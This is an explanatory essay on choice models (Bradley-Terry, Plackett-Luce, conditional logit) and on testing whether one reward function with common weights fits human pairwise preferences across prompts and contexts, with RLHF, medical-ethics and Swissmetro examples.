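# Fitting one reward function to human pairwise choices made in different contexts

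## Pairwise choices, contexts and what it means to share a reward function

In a pairwise choice, a person picks one of two alternatives, such as two train journeys, two cars or two answers to a question. A reward function gives each alternative a number, such that people choose alternatives with higher numbers more often. Economists call this number utility. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, trace the idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1920s research into food preferences to the economist Daniel McFadden, who used it to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built. Developers of language models now use the same idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that the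 reward model scores highly.

The choices used to fit one reward function usually come from different situations. Different people answer different questions about different pairs, under different prompts (the text that a user gives a language model). Fitting one reward function to all these choices assumes that something stays the same across situations, and there is more than one possibility for what that is.

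### Why people compare instead of rating

A score from 1 to 5 for each response carries more information than a win or loss, but people often cannot report accurately how much they like something, as Csiszár (2009), in *On L-decomposability of random orderings*, observes of consumer surveys. Ratings also depend on unknown cut-offs, which comparisons do not have. In the standard model of a five-point scale, which Koyejo's slides set out, a person gives a 4 when the utility falls between two cut-offs, and the analyst has to estimate four cut-offs along with the reward function. A strict rater and a generous one may have different cut-offs even if they rank all the responses in the same order.

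Comparisons have a further advantage in RLHF, where the obvious alternative is to have people write model answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argues that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same main title, add that no single "correct" response can easily capture qualities such as tone, politeness or creativity. Some early RLHF projects let people mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response to the other, but according to Lambert, they reduced the mark to a win or loss before training the reward model.

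When a person prefers one response, it wins only relative to the response it was compared with. Lambert points out that the winning response is often not correct in any absolute sense, because both may be wrong and the person picks the less wrong one.

### From noisy choices to a reward function

People are not perfectly consistent. The same person may pick differently from the same pair on two occasions, and two people with the same information may disagree. Random utility theory deals with this by adding noise to the reward. Heiss (2002), in *Structural choice analysis with nested logit models*, writes the utility of alternative $j$ for person $i$ as

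$$U_{ij} = V_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $V$ depends on things that the analyst has measured and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else. The person picks the alternative with the highest $U$. With $r$ for the measured part, which is the reward, a person facing A and B picks A when $r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B$, or equivalently when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B$. The probability of that event depends on the difference between the two rewards and on how the noise behaves, and on nothing else.

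Heiss attributes the noise to the analyst's ignorance. The traveller knows which journey is best, but the researcher has information on only some of the reasons. Thurstone attributed the noise to the chooser, on whom the same option has a different effect from one moment to the next. McFadden, writing in ACCESS Magazine, recalls that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce when he made the idea practical for economic data. The algebra is the same under both interpretations, but the difference matters once there are several contexts. If the noise consists of unmeasured reasons, there is little cause to expect the same amount of it in every context.

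To get a formula the analyst must assume a shape for the noise. The usual assumption is that each alternative receives an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-x))$. The difference between two such draws follows the standard logistic distribution, a fact that Nadarajah and Kotz, in *A Generalized Logistic Distribution*, describe as well known. The probability of choosing A is then

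$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the name for the logistic function.

The quickest way to see why is to think of two alarm clocks that ring at random times. If a waiting time $T$ is exponentially distributed with rate $\lambda$, then $-\log T$ has a Gumbel distribution centred on $\log \lambda$, as Lancaster University's *The Extreme Value (aka Gumbel) Distribution* records. So $r_A + \varepsilon_A$ behaves exactly like $-\log T_A$, where clock A rings at rate $a = e^{r_A}$, and likewise for B with rate $b = e^{r_B}$. The larger sum belongs to the shorter wait, which means that A wins when its clock rings first. Clock A rings at time $t$ with density $a e^{-at}$, and clock B is still silent at that time with probability $e^{-bt}$. Multiplying the two and integrating over all $t$ gives

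$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_0^\infty a e^{-at} e^{-bt}\,dt = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ yields the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons is this same formula; *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls $a$ and $b$ the strengths of the two items and their logarithms the utilities.

Nothing about people requires the noise to be Gumbel. Koyejo notes that normally distributed noise also works and gives the probit model, whose curve looks much the same. The assumption that the two noise draws are independent matters more, and it fails in some ordinary cases.

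### Odds, log-odds and maximum likelihood

If A wins with probability $p$, the odds on A are $p/(1-p)$. If A wins three times for every loss, the probability is 0.75 and the odds are 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and under the logistic formula they equal the reward difference $r_A - r_B$, so the size of that difference can be interpreted. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%. Each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

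The analyst can't observe rewards and has to infer them from people's choices. Maximum likelihood selects the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose A beat B in three of four comparisons. The probability of those results is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which is greatest at $p = 0.75$, so the estimated reward difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

With thousands of alternatives, most of which are compared only once, a computer searches for the rewards that maximise the sum of the log-probabilities. Lambert writes the same goal as minimising a penalty, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, for each comparison. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. Because confident mistakes add large penalties, the fit adjusts most where a few contexts flatly contradict the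 rest.

Fitting a separate reward to each alternative gives no way to score responses that nobody has compared yet. The usual remedy is to describe each alternative by measured attributes, such as cost, length or accuracy, and make the reward a weighted sum of them. An attribute's weight is the amount that one unit of it adds to the reward. Liu and colleagues observe that, because only differences in reward affect the choices, estimating the weights amounts to a logistic regression of the choices on the differences between the two alternatives' attributes. In a language-model reward model, the attributes are the numbers in the network's internal representation of the prompt and response. There are 768 of these in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, and they have no labels such as "accuracy". The reward is still a weighted sum of them.

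### What counts as a comparison context

A comparison context is the set of circumstances that may affect a choice. It covers the prompt or task, the other option, the question the person has to answer, and the person choosing.

Liu and colleagues discuss an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied with only the name of Jacob Zuma, a former president. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and recommended checking recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was both more accurate and much longer, so an analyst cannot tell from this one choice whether accuracy or length mattered. The same caveats also might not please somebody who had asked for the capital of France.

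Transport gives the clearest example of how the rival option matters. Heiss considers travellers who choose between car, train, bus and plane, and notes that some unmeasured trait may affect the appeal of both bus and train. A dislike of travelling with strangers would be one such trait. It cancels out when the choice is between bus and train but not when it is between bus and car, which makes the second choice harder to predict from fares and journey times. Independent noise is a poor assumption in ordinary cases like this one.

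The question matters because people can answer different questions about the same pair of options. Lambert, drawing on work in development economics, separates "what do I want?" from "is X better than Y?". A patient may well agree that the longer of two explanations is better and still want the shorter one. The screen layout is also part of the context, since Lambert reports that the way an interface displays the options influences which one people prefer.

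Choices can depend on who is choosing. In Heiss's data on 210 travellers between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne, those with higher incomes were more inclined to choose the plane over the car, bus or train. Koyejo remarks that most machine-learning applications nevertheless pool individuals into one model.

The standard RLHF reward model accounts for only some of these circumstances. Its inputs are a prompt and a response, so it can in principle learn that length is welcome under one prompt and unwelcome under another. It has no input for the rival response, the question or the person, so any influence they have must either average out or be treated as noise. Lambert suggests that the low accuracy across respondents in RLHF data may hide differences in context between users, which the model aggregates without resolving.

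### Weights, scale and zero point

Suppose responses differ in only two attributes: accuracy, scored from 0 to 10, and length, in hundreds of words. People choose between a short, careful response (accuracy 9, 200 words) and a long, looser one (accuracy 7, 500 words), once for a medical question and once for a request for a bedtime story. In the story, accuracy might mean that a hedgehog hibernates in the right season. The short response is 2 points more accurate and 3 units shorter. Invented but plausible weights give the following choices.

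| Prompt | Weight of accuracy | Weight of length | Reward difference (short minus long) | Chance that the short response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 1.0 | −0.2 | 2.6 | 93% |
| Bedtime story | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 31% |

Three things could be the same or different under the two prompts.

Contexts share weights when one unit of an attribute adds the same amount to the reward in each of them. The contexts in the table do not share weights. A point of accuracy adds five times as much to the reward in the medical answer as in the story, and extra length lowers the reward in one and raises it in the other.

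A context's scale is the factor that multiplies all its reward differences to give log-odds. It is large where choices are consistent and small where they are noisy. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of Gumbel noise with scale $\mu$ as $\pi^2/6\mu^2$, so halving the scale quadruples the variance. If tired people judged the medical answers and the scale fell from 1 to 0.5, the reward difference of 2.6 would give log-odds of 1.3, and the short response would win 79% of the time instead of 93%, though the judges would still weigh accuracy and length in the same proportion.

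The zero point of a context is a constant added to every reward in that context, regardless of the answer's attributes. Two contexts share a zero point when the same reward, such as 3, represents the same quality in both. Adding 10 to the reward of every medical answer would leave the difference at 2.6 and the probability at 93%, so no comparison between two medical answers could reveal the change.

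Heiss shows that the choices do not determine everything in this list. Adding a constant to all utilities changes no probability, and neither does multiplying all of them, noise included, by the same positive factor. The conditional logit model of economics therefore fixes the variance of the noise at $\pi^2/6$ by convention, and the analyst recovers each weight multiplied by the scale. Koyejo calls this "ok within a single context", but comparing across datasets requires some normalisation. The numbers in the table are easy to diagnose because a change of scale alone would shrink both weights in the same proportion and could never turn −0.2 into 0.4.

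There is also a loose sense in which any set of contexts shares a reward function, because one function that takes the prompt as an input can use different weights for medical questions and stories. Liu and colleagues write the reward as $\eta^\top \phi(x, y)$, a single list of weights $\eta$ applied to attributes $\phi$ of the prompt $x$ and response $y$. If those attributes include "accuracy, when the question is medical" and "accuracy, when the request is for a story", the list can weight accuracy differently in the two contexts. The claim that contexts share a reward function is therefore trivially true unless the analyst fixes the attributes, defines them the same way everywhere and gives each of them one weight. Economists call an attribute with one weight for all alternatives generic, and they treat the equality of weights as a restriction that data can reject.

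Two questions remain: which of the three things contexts must share for one reward function to work, and which of them the choices can reveal. The first answer depends partly on how the reward function is used. To rank several responses to the same medical question, a developer needs the right weights for medical questions and can ignore the zero point. To say whether the model writes better stories than medical answers, the developer needs a common zero point, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot establish.

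## Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and conditional logit compared

Bradley-Terry models choices between two options, conditional logit models choices from a larger set, and Plackett-Luce models full rankings. All three assume that people pick each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. They differ in the task people are given and in whether each item has its own reward or the reward is computed from attributes. These differences determine what a model holds fixed when the competing option, the set of options or the prompt changes.

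### The formulas and their origins

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in the 1920s to score tournaments. Each item $i$ has a strength $a_i = e^{r_i}$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{a_i}{a_i + a_j}$$

The parameters are the rewards, one for each of the $n$ items. Because only differences between rewards affect the choice probabilities, the analyst sets one reward to zero and estimates the other $n-1$. The model works best with few items and many comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of two language models at a time. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, and the fit gave each language model a single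 score.

The psychologist Duncan Luce took a different route in 1959. He started from a condition on choices from sets of any size, now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) states it as

$$\frac{P(i \mid S_1)}{P(j \mid S_1)} = \frac{P(i \mid S_2)}{P(j \mid S_2)}$$

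for any two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ that contain both $i$ and $j$. As Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, notes, Luce derived the whole choice formula from this requirement. The argument is short, provided that every option has some chance. Take any item as a reference and let $a_i$ be the odds of $i$ against it. In a set that includes the reference item, the odds of $i$ against $j$ must be $a_i/a_j$, and the condition says that they stay the same when the reference item leaves the set. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so

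$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{k \in S} a_k}$$

With two items in the set, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

In 1975 the statistician Robin Plackett applied the same idea to rankings. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the person picks the best item from the full list, then the best of those remaining, and so on until one is left. The probability of ranking $J$ items in the order 1, 2, …, $J$ is the product

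$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ J) = \prod_{m=1}^{J-1} \frac{a_m}{a_m + a_{m+1} + \dots + a_J}$$

The parameters are again one reward per item. Different fields found the model independently, and the manual for the statistics package Stata lists "rank-ordered logit" and "exploded logit" as other names for it. "Exploded" refers to breaking one ranking of $J$ items into $J-1$ choices.

Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, published in 1974, builds the reward from attributes. If $z_j$ is the list of attributes of alternative $j$ and $\beta$ the list of weights, then

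$$P(j \mid S) = \frac{e^{\beta^\top z_j}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{\beta^\top z_k}}$$

The parameters are now the weights, one per attribute, regardless of the number of alternatives. William Greene's textbook chapter *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts* credits McFadden with proving that independent and identically distributed noise gives this formula if and only if it is Gumbel.

### How the models nest

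Conditional logit gives each item a separate reward when the only attributes are indicators of which item it is. Each indicator equals 1 for its own item and 0 for the rest, so an item's weighted sum is the weight of its own indicator. With these attributes, conditional logit is Bradley-Terry if people choose from pairs, and Plackett-Luce if they choose repeatedly from whatever items remain. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that Plackett-Luce with two items reduces to Bradley-Terry.

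Three items with rewards 1, 0 and −1 have strengths of 2.718, 1 and 0.368. Item 1 beats item 2 with probability 2.718/3.718, or 0.731. When all three are on offer, people choose item 1 with probability 2.718/4.086, or 0.665. To produce the order 1-2-3, a person has to pick item 1 from all three and then item 2 over item 3, which happens with probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The probabilities of the other orders are calculated the same way.

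| Order | Probability of the first pick | Probability of the second pick | Probability of the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| 1-3-2 | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| 2-1-3 | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| 2-3-1 | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| 3-1-2 | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| 3-2-1 | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

Item 1 finishes above item 2 in three of these orders, and the probabilities of those orders add up to 0.731, the same as in a direct comparison. If rankings follow Plackett-Luce, an analyst can therefore split them into pairs, fit Bradley-Terry and recover the same rewards. But the pairs from one ranking are not independent, so counting them as separate comparisons overstates the evidence.

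The probability of a ranking also depends on whether people start by choosing the best item or by rejecting the worst. Allison and Christakis (1994) point out this lack of reversibility in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*. If people in the example reject each remaining item with a probability proportional to $e^{-r}$, every pairwise probability stays the same, but the probability of the order 1-3-2 rises from 0.179 to 0.216. The difference arises because the Gumbel distribution is skewed.

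### Replacing item rewards with attribute weights

Building rewards from attributes restricts how they relate to each other, while giving each item its own reward does not. The analyst can check the restriction against data. Allison and Christakis gave each item its own reward when they analyzed a questionnaire in which physicians ranked eight forms of life support from most to least likely to be withdrawn. After excluding physicians who had not answered or had ranked everything equally, they had 413 rankings. They set the reward of antibiotics to zero and estimated the other seven. Blood products had the highest reward, 0.99, so the odds of preferring to withdraw them over antibiotics were about 2.7 to 1. Intravenous fluids had the lowest.

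The seven item rewards don't explain why the physicians ranked the eight therapies as they did. Allison and Christakis therefore had 23 lung specialists outside the main sample score each therapy on six attributes, including expense, scarcity, invasiveness and how quickly the patient dies after withdrawal. They then replaced the item rewards with six attribute weights. The physicians in the main sample preferred to withdraw therapies that are scarce, expensive or invasive, or whose withdrawal leads to a rapid death.

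Six weights have replaced seven free rewards, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing whether the attributes account for the rewards. A seventh attribute would have reproduced the item rewards exactly and left nothing to test. The analyst fits both versions and compares the probability each assigns to the observed choices. If the attributes account for the rewards, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters saved. A test with one degree of freedom is lenient, and replacing the seven rewards with two attributes would have been a much stronger claim. Rodríguez recommends having far fewer attributes than alternatives.

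In return, the analyst can predict how physicians would rank a ninth therapy from its six attribute scores alone, and the prediction is good if the attributes cover what physicians care about.

Rewards for language-model responses almost have to be predicted from features of the responses rather than estimated separately. Sun and colleagues note that a preference dataset with $N$ responses often contains only $N/2$ comparisons, because each response appears once. Estimating $N$ separate rewards takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. Sports analysts also have too few results for a new team, so they predict its strength from facts such as its line-up or funding. The linear version of this approach, which Springall proposed in 1973, amounts to a conditional logit on pairs.

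### What stays the same across rivals and stages

Each model makes its own assumption about what a change of context leaves alone.

| Model | What people do | Free parameters | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Pick one of two items | One reward per item, less one | An item's reward against every rival |
| Plackett-Luce | Rank a list | One reward per item, less one | An item's reward against every rival and at every stage of the ranking |
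| Conditional logit | Pick one from a set of any size | One weight per attribute | An attribute's weight for every alternative and in every set |

The assumption that rewards stay the same across stages is open to doubt, since people may choose their first few picks carefully and rush the rest. Allison and Christakis tested it by giving every therapy one reward for the first four places and another for the later places. If the rewards had been stable, the test statistic would have been around 7. It was 74.3, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

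Carelessness does not explain the result well. Careless picks would add noise, which pulls all the estimated rewards towards zero, but the standard deviation of the rewards fell only from 0.81 to 0.77. The therapies that physicians were most ready to withdraw had lower rewards in the later places, while the rewards of those they were least ready to withdraw stayed the same or fell further. Because all the rewards are relative to antibiotics, Allison and Christakis suggest that the simplest explanation is a higher reward for antibiotics in the later places. They also judge that the discrepancy is fairly safe to ignore, because the order of the therapies was about the same at both stages and discarding the later ranks would waste a lot of data.

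An earlier economics paper, *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987), found a more regular pattern in people's rankings of eight mobile-phone options. The estimated weights shrank as the analysis included more of the lower ranks. If all weights shrink by the same factor, only the scale has changed. Hausman and Ruud proposed a model that lets the amount of noise differ from rank to rank.

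Later work has made such findings harder to interpret. *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* (Yan and Yoo, 2014) considers three alternatives with true rewards of 2.221, 1.111 and 0, ranked by people with perfectly stable preferences. It departs from the standard model only by drawing the noise from a uniform distribution with the same variance as the Gumbel. With unlimited data, a fit to the first choices gives rewards of 2.213 and 1.273, while a fit to the full rankings gives 1.845 and 0.882. The rewards shrink even though nobody has grown careless, which would shrink them in the same way.

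Differences between people can have a similar effect, as Allison and Christakis mention. Only people who left both A and B until late reveal a late-stage preference between them, and their tastes may differ from those of people who picked one of the two early. So a failed stability test shows that the Plackett-Luce model is wrong somewhere, but doesn't by itself establish that anyone's preferences changed between the first pick and the last.

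### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known case against independence of irrelevant alternatives involves commuters who choose between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. In Rodríguez's version, half take the train, and the other half don't care about a bus's colour and split evenly between the two buses. The shares are therefore 50%, 25% and 25%. The choice formula reproduces these shares if the train has a reward of $\log 2$ and each bus a reward of 0.

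Now suppose the blue bus stops running. Its passengers would presumably take the red one, leaving half the commuters on the train and half on the bus. But the formula keeps the odds of train against red bus at 2 to 1, as they were with three options, so it predicts that two thirds of the commuters will take the train. That would require a third of the blue bus's passengers to switch to the red bus and two thirds to switch to the train.

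The error comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options, when an unmeasured dislike of buses lowers the appeal of both buses at once. Greene remarks that the fixed odds are useful for estimation but unattractive as a description of behaviour. The same error can arise when people choose between a brief language-model response and two long ones that are nearly identical, because an unmeasured dislike of long responses lowers the appeal of both.

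Pairwise data cannot be used to test whether the odds between two options change when other options are added, because A and B only appear together in the set that contains nothing else. A model can therefore fit pairwise choices well and still mispredict choices from larger sets. In the bus example, commuters choosing between any two of the train, the red bus and the blue bus split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model with three equal rewards fits these choices perfectly, but it predicts that each option will get a third of the commuters when all three run, and the train actually gets half.

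A model fitted to pairwise choices can predict those choices exactly and still be wrong about choices from larger sets. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives ways to train language models on picks from larger sets and on partial rankings, using McFadden's formula with rewards that depend on the prompt. Such data would show where independence of irrelevant alternatives fails if the same responses appeared in sets of different sizes.

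### The condition that pairs can test

Pairs do allow another test. If the log-odds of A against B equal $r_A - r_B$, then the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, so the odds are 4 to 1 in each case. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so A must beat C with odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.941. If A beat C with probability 0.85 instead, people would still rank the items A, B, C, but no three rewards could produce all three probabilities.

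The number of such constraints grows quickly with the number of items. Ten items make 45 pairs but have only nine free rewards, so nine well-chosen probabilities fix the other 36. The condition is also sufficient. If the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, then setting one item's reward to zero and each other item's reward to its log-odds against that item reproduces every pairwise probability.

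Testing the condition takes a lot of data. Suppose people compare each of the three pairs 100 times, and A beats C in 85 comparisons instead of the expected 94. The sum of the log-odds around the loop then differs from zero by about 1.04, with a standard error of 0.45, which suggests a violation but does not establish one. The expected count also depends on the shape of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, and under that model A would beat C with probability 0.954. A small violation may therefore mean only that the noise is not Gumbel. A large violation, or a loop in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, rules out a single reward per item whatever the noise, and the model then needs weights that depend on the pair.

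Preference datasets for language models seldom permit the test. When each response is compared with only one other, the comparisons form no loops, and some set of rewards can match any pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The model can then fit poorly only because of the attributes it uses to compute rewards.

### When a dataset admits Bradley-Terry rewards

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the condition for datasets with many prompts. Let $P(x, y, y')$ be the probability that a comparison drawn from the dataset has prompt $x$, winner $y$ and loser $y'$. Dividing this by the probability of the opposite result, $P(x, y', y)$, gives the odds of $y$ against $y'$. Their Proposition 4.2 says that Bradley-Terry rewards exist exactly when some positive function $h$ satisfies

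$$\text{odds of } y \text{ against } y' = \frac{h(x, y)}{h(x, y')}$$

for every pair of responses that the dataset compares. The odds have to split into one number for each response, and the logarithm of that number is the reward. The loop condition follows at once, because on multiplying the odds around a loop every $h$ appears once on top and once underneath.

Their Theorem 4.4 gives a way of collecting data that guarantees the condition. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the loser comes independently from a distribution $p_-$. The odds of $y$ against $y'$ are then

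$$\frac{p_+(y \mid x)\, p_-(y' \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)\, p_-(y \mid x)}$$

which splits in the required way with $h = p_+/p_-$. The reward is $\log(p_+/p_-)$. The theorem also has a converse: if a dataset's choice probabilities fit Bradley-Terry, some pair of independent distributions would have produced the same probabilities.

Suppose a good writer produces responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a bad writer produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the good writer's response always counts as the winner. A then wins against B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and loses to it with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds are 3 to 1. Likewise, the odds are 5 to 1 for B against C and 15 to 1 for A against C, which is the product of the other two odds, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. Developers come close to this case when they build comparisons from a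 stronger and a weaker language model. The reward then measures how much more typical a response is of the stronger model than of the weaker one, which need not match how much people would like it.

Independence fails when the winner depends on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a preferred response made by editing the rejected one, where an analyst who knows the loser can infer a great deal about the winner. If the edited version also wins every time, the odds are infinite and no finite rewards can match them. When independence fails, training still settles on the rewards whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones. Pukdee and colleagues admit that independence may be difficult to test for long texts.

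### One function without common weights

Proposition 4.2 applies to each prompt separately, so the function $h$ can take any positive values under a medical question and different ones under a request for a story. A dataset can therefore meet the condition even if people weigh accuracy and length in opposite ways under the two prompts.

Neural reward models can also weight the same property of a response differently for different prompts. Such a model is a conditional logit whose attributes are learned in training. Its final-layer weights are the same for every prompt, but they apply to attributes that the network computes from the prompt and the response together.

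The earlier example with a medical question and a bedtime story shows how this works. Let $m$ be 1 for the medical question and 0 for the story. A single formula then reproduces both sets of weights:

$$r = 0.2\,\text{accuracy} + 0.8\,(m \times \text{accuracy}) + 0.4\,\text{length} - 0.6\,(m \times \text{length})$$

This is one reward function with four attributes, and each attribute's weight is the same under every prompt. But adding a hundred words raises the reward of a story by 0.4 and lowers the reward of a medical answer by 0.2. A network that learns something equivalent to $m \times \text{length}$ has learned a separate weight for length in medical answers. The architecture allows this, but whether it happens depends on the training data.

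The attribute $m$ on its own would not affect the choice, because it would only move the zero point of the reward. Similarly, in Greene's example of shoppers choosing between three shopping centres, income can affect the choice only when it is multiplied by something that differs between the centres. A prompt likewise affects people's choices only by changing how much they value the responses' attributes.

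"One reward function" can therefore refer to two claims of very different strength. The weak claim is that some function $r(x, y)$ of the prompt and the response predicts the choices, and it holds whenever each prompt, taken by itself, satisfies the Bradley-Terry condition. The strong claim is that the weights are common. For a fixed list of attributes $z$, such as accuracy and length, it says that

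$$r(x, y) = \beta^\top z(x, y) + c(x)$$

with the same $\beta$ for every prompt, where $c(x)$ is the prompt's zero point. In the medical example this would require the weights 0.8 and −0.6 on the two products to be zero. A neural reward model that predicts well supports the weak claim and leaves the strong one open, since it would predict equally well whether those two weights were zero or not.

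## The equal-coefficient restriction and how to test it

An analyst can test whether an attribute has the same weight everywhere by comparing two fits, as with the physicians' rankings of life support. Here one fit uses a common weight and the other uses separate weights. Transport economists developed this test for weights that might differ between alternatives, such as train and car, but it works the same way for weights that might differ between contexts.

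### Attributes that vary and weights that vary

The term "alternative-specific" can describe either a variable whose value differs by alternative or a coefficient that does, and the two meanings are easy to confuse. The manual entry for Stata's conditional logit command, *cmclogit*, has an example with invented data on 885 people choosing an American, Japanese, European or Korean car. The number of local dealerships differs by nationality, so Stata calls it an alternative-specific variable, even though it has a single coefficient. One more dealership adds 0.045 to the reward of a car of any nationality. A buyer's income is a case-specific variable because it is the same for every car, but its coefficient differs by alternative. Relative to an American car, an extra $1,000 of income adds 0.015 to the reward of a Japanese car and 0.034 to that of a European one, and subtracts 0.038 from that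 of a Korean one.

Under the equal-coefficient restriction, a franc of train fare lowers the reward by as much as a franc spent on driving, even if the two journeys cost different amounts. If this holds, cost has a generic coefficient; otherwise, it has alternative-specific ones.

A model with alternative-specific coefficients is still a conditional logit. The analyst multiplies the attribute by an indicator for each alternative, using products as in the formula for medical questions and stories. R-universe's *The relation between baseline logit and conditional logit models* uses such products to rewrite a model with separate coefficients for every alternative in conditional logit form. The common-weight model is nested in this model as the special case in which the new weights are equal, so the analyst can test that restriction.

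### The Swissmetro example

Swissmetro was a plan for an underground magnetic-levitation railway that would link Swiss cities at up to 500 km/h. Nobody could ride it, so researchers asked travellers to make hypothetical choices. Each survey respondent chose nine times between the train, Swissmetro and, for car owners, the car (Bierlaire, 2017, *Swissmetro*).

EPFL's *Swissmetro* (2015), a teaching exercise from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, fits two models to 6,768 of these choices. The first has generic coefficients:

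$$V_{\text{car}} = a_{\text{car}} + \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_{\text{car}} + \beta_{\text{cost}}\,\text{cost}_{\text{car}}$$

$$V_{\text{train}} = \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_{\text{train}} + \beta_{\text{cost}}\,\text{cost}_{\text{train}} + \beta_{\text{head}}\,\text{headway}_{\text{train}}$$

$$V_{\text{SM}} = a_{\text{SM}} + \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_{\text{SM}} + \beta_{\text{cost}}\,\text{cost}_{\text{SM}} + \beta_{\text{head}}\,\text{headway}_{\text{SM}}$$

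Time is in minutes, cost is in Swiss francs, and headway is the number of minutes between departures. The constants $a_{\text{car}}$ and $a_{\text{SM}}$ capture whatever makes those modes more or less attractive than the train for unmeasured reasons. The second model replaces $\beta_{\text{cost}}$ with three weights and leaves everything else alone:

$$V_{\text{car}} = a_{\text{car}} + \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_{\text{car}} + \beta_{\text{cost,car}}\,\text{cost}_{\text{car}}$$

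$$V_{\text{train}} = \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_{\text{train}} + \beta_{\text{cost,train}}\,\text{cost}_{\text{train}} + \beta_{\text{head}}\,\text{headway}_{\text{train}}$$

$$V_{\text{SM}} = a_{\text{SM}} + \beta_{\text{time}}\,\text{time}_{\text{SM}} + \beta_{\text{cost,SM}}\,\text{cost}_{\text{SM}} + \beta_{\text{head}}\,\text{headway}_{\text{SM}}$$

| | Common cost weight | Separate cost weights |
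|---|---|---|
| Cost, car | −0.0108 | −0.00949 |
| Cost, Swissmetro | −0.0108 | −0.0109 |
| Cost, train | −0.0108 | −0.0293 |
| Time | −0.0128 | −0.0111 |
| Headway | −0.00535 | −0.00542 |
| Constant, car | 0.189 | −0.971 |
| Constant, Swissmetro | 0.451 | −0.444 |
| Log-likelihood | −5315.386 | −5068.559 |
| Estimated parameters | 5 | 7 |

The second model has two extra parameters, so the chi-squared test has two degrees of freedom. If the three true weights were equal, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood, would exceed 5.991 in only 5% of large samples. In the exercise it is

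$$-2(-5315.386 + 5068.559) = 493.654$$

and EPFL rejects the common cost weight.

Separate cost weights also change the implied value of time. *Statistical Tests*, a set of EPFL lecture slides by Stathopoulos, shows that this value, the extra cost that offsets a minute saved, is the time weight divided by the cost weight. With a common cost weight, the value of time is about 71 francs per hour for every mode. With separate weights, it is 70 francs for the car, 61 for Swissmetro and 23 for the train. A railway that relied on the common weight would overestimate threefold what its passengers would pay for a faster service.

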